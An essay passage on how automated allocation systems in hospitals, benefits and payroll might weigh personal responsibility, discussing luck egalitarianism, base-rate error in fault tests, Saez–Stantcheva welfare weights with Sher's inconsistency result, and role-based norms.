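Some luck egalitarians would go much further. In a proposal Anderson describes, the philosopher Eric Rakowski would use scientific studies to divide a patient's risk of illness between involuntary causes, such as faulty genes, and voluntary ones, such as a fatty diet. Public funding for the patient's care would fall in proportion to the voluntary part. If studies attributed 70% of the risk to genes and 30% to diet, the public would pay $35,000 of a $50,000 bill.

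John Roemer would also adjust for social influences, by ranking people's efforts only against those of others in similar circumstances. Suppose two smokers have lung cancer, and each smoked for the median number of years for people of their sex, race, class and occupation. Under Roemer's rule they would get equal help, even if one smoked for eight years and the other for 25. Anderson objects that Roemer does not consider what a state expresses when it holds different classes of citizens to different standards of responsible behaviour. Using one standard for everyone would avoid that message, but it would penalise people for growing up among smokers.

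More data can't solve every problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that effort can't be separated from luck. If so, a longer record would only add detail about their combined effects, and a system still couldn't use it to judge effort alone.

Data can reduce ordinary mistakes, but the benefit depends on what share of people are at fault. Suppose 1,000 people apply for help and 100 of them are responsible for their need. A test that classifies 90% of each group correctly flags 90 of the 100 responsible people and 90 of the 900 blameless ones. If everyone flagged gets less help, half of the people penalised are blameless.

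The same test gives very different results when the number of responsible people changes.

| Responsible people among 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Blameless share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 250 | 225 | 75 | 25% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

If r is the share of applicants who are at fault, the blameless share of those flagged is (1 − r) / (1 + 8r). A designer therefore can't tell from the test's accuracy alone how many of the people it penalises will be blameless. A test that works acceptably in one city may do great harm in another where few applicants are at fault.

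Whether the test is worth using also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With 100 responsible applicants, it penalises one blameless person for each responsible one, so using it makes sense only if a wrongful penalty is no worse than letting a responsible person off. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that standard the test would fail even in the last row of the table, where it penalises nine responsible people for each blameless one. Somebody has to choose the standard, and a lower one may be reasonable here because losing part of a grant is not as bad as going to prison.

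Suppose more data raised the accuracy to 99%. With 100 responsible applicants, the test would flag 99 of them and nine blameless people, so about 8% of those flagged would be blameless, which is a large improvement. But if only ten applicants were responsible, half of those flagged would still be blameless.

The improvement also reduces privacy. To find 100 people, the system has to examine the diets, spending or medical histories of all 1,000, including 900 who have done nothing to justify the intrusion. Letting people volunteer their records would help only partly, because if most blameless applicants shared theirs, anyone who refused would start to look guilty.

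The figure of 90% is also hard to verify, because no later event reveals whether a smoker was responsible for his habit, whereas a bank can check a forecast of default by waiting to see who repays. Developers could measure only how often the test agreed with human judges. Language models already rate people's responsibility for their habits much as the public does on average, but we can infer little from this about whether either is right.

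Errors matter somewhat less when two patients need the only available treatment, because whatever the hospital does, one of them must go without. Suppose both come from the population with 100 responsible people in 1,000, and the 90% test flags one of them. The flagged patient has a 50% chance of being responsible, and the other has a chance of about 1%. Treating the unflagged patient first would put a blameless patient behind a responsible one in fewer than one case in 100. But in nearly half of cases both patients are blameless, and the flagged one loses the even chance of treatment that a random choice would have given, because the test wrongly flagged them.

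The case for richer data is therefore strongest where an institution will judge people anyway, as insurers do. If a hospital ignores fault, it makes no mistakes about fault that data could correct, and even a better test would expose its patients to errors and intrusion they now avoid.

### Four designs

To avoid these harms, a designer can limit what the system judges. The main options differ in what information they need, whom they can treat unjustly, and who can be asked to justify the result.

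| Design | What it needs to know | Whom it can wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | How much each person wants each outcome | People whose past conduct gives them a stronger claim | The developer and the institution using the system |
| Preferences within entitlements | The rules, who meets their conditions, and preferences where the rules leave a choice | People whom the rules treat unjustly | The legislature or institution that made the rules |
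| Weights based on responsibility | Preferences, facts about responsibility, and how much those facts should count | Blameless people whom the system misjudges or groups with others | Whoever set the weights |
| Human decision on desert | Forecasts and records from the system, and the claimant's own account | People whom the decision-maker misjudges | The decision-maker and the institution |

A system that counts only preferences ignores why the soldier smoked, but it still needs a lot of data on how much everyone affected wants each outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that optimising the combined preferences of all humanity would be computationally intractable and would risk concentrating immense power. A hospital's problem is much smaller, but people the system treats unfairly may struggle to find anyone who accepts responsibility. Developers can say they only gave people what they wanted,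 even though the developers also decided that past conduct would not count.

An automated system has less to judge when it applies entitlements instead of assessing desert. If a firm has promised a bonus to whoever completes a project, the system only has to check who completed it. It then uses preferences only for what the rules leave open, such as whether the recipient takes the bonus in cash or as extra holiday. The system can't correct a bad rule, but a dissatisfied worker knows which rule to challenge and who made it.

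This design could also guarantee whatever people need to live as equal citizens, as Anderson favours. To keep the guarantee affordable, she limits the range of goods it covers and expects people to take responsibility for the rest. The guarantee would not depend on how the soldier came to smoke. But if two patients had equal claims to the last hospital bed, the system would still need a lottery or some other rule to choose between them.

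### Weights for responsibility

Economists have developed a way to include judgements about responsibility in a weighted sum. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, assign each person a weight for how much society values giving that person another dollar. The weight can reflect how deserving people think that person is, even if their judgement rests on facts that don't affect the person's welfare. A small tax change that leaves revenue the same is an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. For example, moving $1 from someone with a weight of 0.5 to someone with a weight of 1 produces a net weighted gain of 0.5.

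Saez and Stantcheva give the example of people who don't work. Those who couldn't work even without benefits get a standard weight, and those who would work if there were no benefits, whom they call "free loaders", get a weight of zero. Tax officials can't tell the two groups apart, so they use the average for everyone without a job. If 20 of 30 such people can't work and ten could, the average is two-thirds of the standard weight. If only five of 50 could find a job during a recession, the average would rise to 90%. The method therefore supports more generous benefits in recessions.

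Averaging avoids intrusive interviews and false accusations. But in the first case it lowers benefits for all 20 people who can't work because of ten others. A test that was right 90% of the time would wrongly flag about two of the 20 and could leave the others' benefits intact. A designer has to choose between a small injustice to many blameless people and a larger one to a few.

The method can also be inconsistent. Saez and Stantcheva use their weights to judge small changes from an existing tax system, without any overall measure of how good each system is. They acknowledge that the method therefore can't compare two systems if no small change would improve either. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, shows that judgements about small changes nevertheless imply judgements about large ones, and that these can form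 a cycle in which one system is better than a second, the second is better than a third, and the third is better than the first.

Suppose Lena can work but is sometimes just as well off on benefits. Her weight is 1 when she works and 0 when she chooses not to. Omar is richer and always has a weight of 0.5. A government makes four changes in turn.

| Change | Lena | Omar | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
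| Lena is working, and money moves from Omar to her | +$10 | −$11 | 10 − 5.5 = +4.5 |
| New rules lead Lena to stop working, leaving both equally well off | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Lena is not working, and money moves from her to Omar | −$11 | +$10 | 0 + 5 = +5 |
| The old rules return and Lena goes back to work, again leaving both equally well off | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The method counts each change as an improvement or as neutral, yet Lena and Omar both end up $1 poorer. This example ignores the effect of Lena's work on the public budget, but Sher proves that circular rankings arise even among policies that raise the same revenue. An automated system that kept making small adjustments could cycle through the same policies many times.

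Sher also proves that the weights are consistent only if they come from a total in which each person's utility goes through a fixed formula, which can differ from person to person. A person's weight can then depend on how well off she is and on facts about her that the policy doesn't change, but not on something the policy does change, such as how much tax she has paid. Sher concludes that adjusting the weights can't capture ethical values in general, and that economists need to change the utilitarian approach more thoroughly.

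This condition leaves room for some judgements about responsibility. A hospital could multiply Bill's gain by 0.8 because of a risk he took years ago. Its decision today would not change what he did, so the 0.8 would be a fixed weight, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A benefits system is a harder case because its rules affect who works, and therefore whom it would classify as a free loader. Even the hospital would need a reason to choose 0.8. Saez and Stantcheva take society's views as given and suggest that surveys can help recover them, so their method would give Bill a lower weight if public opinion turned against people like him.

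### Leaving desert to people

A person can hear the soldier's explanation, notice that the form omitted something important, and give him reasons he can dispute. Most people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation wanted substantial human oversight. But Anderson's objections were about human officials. Having a person make the decision does not make the questions less intrusive, and officials have prejudices and bad days.

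It might be better to ask about fault only when the answer could change the decision. Suppose a hospital decides that fault can reduce the value of a patient's gain by at most 20%, and Ann would gain 10 units from treatment. Bill gets priority if he would gain more than 12.5, even if he is entirely at fault and she is not. Ann gets priority if he would gain less than 8, even if she is entirely at fault and he is not. The system could decide these cases from the medical forecasts and send only the cases in between to a panel, so many patients would never have to explain themselves.

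Leaving the judgment of fault to a human panel works only if the panel reaches its own conclusion. If it sees a responsibility score and nearly always follows it, the system is deciding while a person takes the blame. It would be safer to give the panel the records and forecasts without a score, and to give patients a right to reply. This takes time that an intensive care unit may not have, and a hospital that can't hold a fair inquiry before treatment would do better to ignore fault than to guess at it.

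### Norms for a particular role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would choose the standard for an AI system according to its purpose, so the norms that people negotiate would differ between social roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which includes respecting the user's values, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to harm others.

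On this approach, desert could matter in one role and not in another. A system that marks exams should give the best marks to the best work, because that is the purpose of marking. Its designers don't need to know whether the top student deserved a good childhood. A payroll system might reward contribution if the staff had agreed to that. A hospital's role is to treat illness, which seems to favour need and expected benefit. But Ann could reply that dividing scarce treatment fairly is also part of the role, so describing what a system is for doesn't settle a dispute about what it should do.

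Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add a stricter condition for systems that exercise power over people. The norms should be legitimate, and designers should be able to justify them to each person with a stake, on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Bill might reject a rule that puts cautious patients first because it invites prying and false accusations. Ann might reject a rule that ignores caution because it makes her share the burden of a risk she avoided. Both complaints seem reasonable, and it's hard to see how to weigh them against each other without first deciding how much responsibility matters.

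I expect people to agree more easily on rewards for visible work than on penalties for private conduct. A firm can announce a bonus in advance and show everyone how it measures results. Penalties for drinking would affect people with addictions most. If the most affected people had a veto, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for some decisions, they would probably use it. But most people in the kidney experiment favoured the patient without a harmful habit, so a simple majority vote might approve such penalties.

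When people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that those people would hypothetically agree on. They also point out that disagreement does little harm when each party can use a separate system without much effect on others. One donor's assistant could favour people who are not to blame for their poverty, while another's could ignore blame. Separate systems can't work for a single waiting list, where one rule applies to everybody.

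Once people have agreed on a norm, it creates entitlements, and the system may need to check only the facts that the norm mentions. People apply their views about desert earlier, when they decide what the norm should be. But vague wording can still leave the system to judge desert. For example, a rule that gives priority to people in need "through no fault of their own" requires the system to decide all the questions about the soldier's smoking.

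It would help if the norm also recorded why a fact counts. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a list of preferences leaves out people's reasons, and that writing values as ordinary text leaves open what values are and how they fit together. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent shared norms and the reasons behind them in a structured form. A kidney exchange that recorded why past drinking counts could stop counting it once that reason no longer applied. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.
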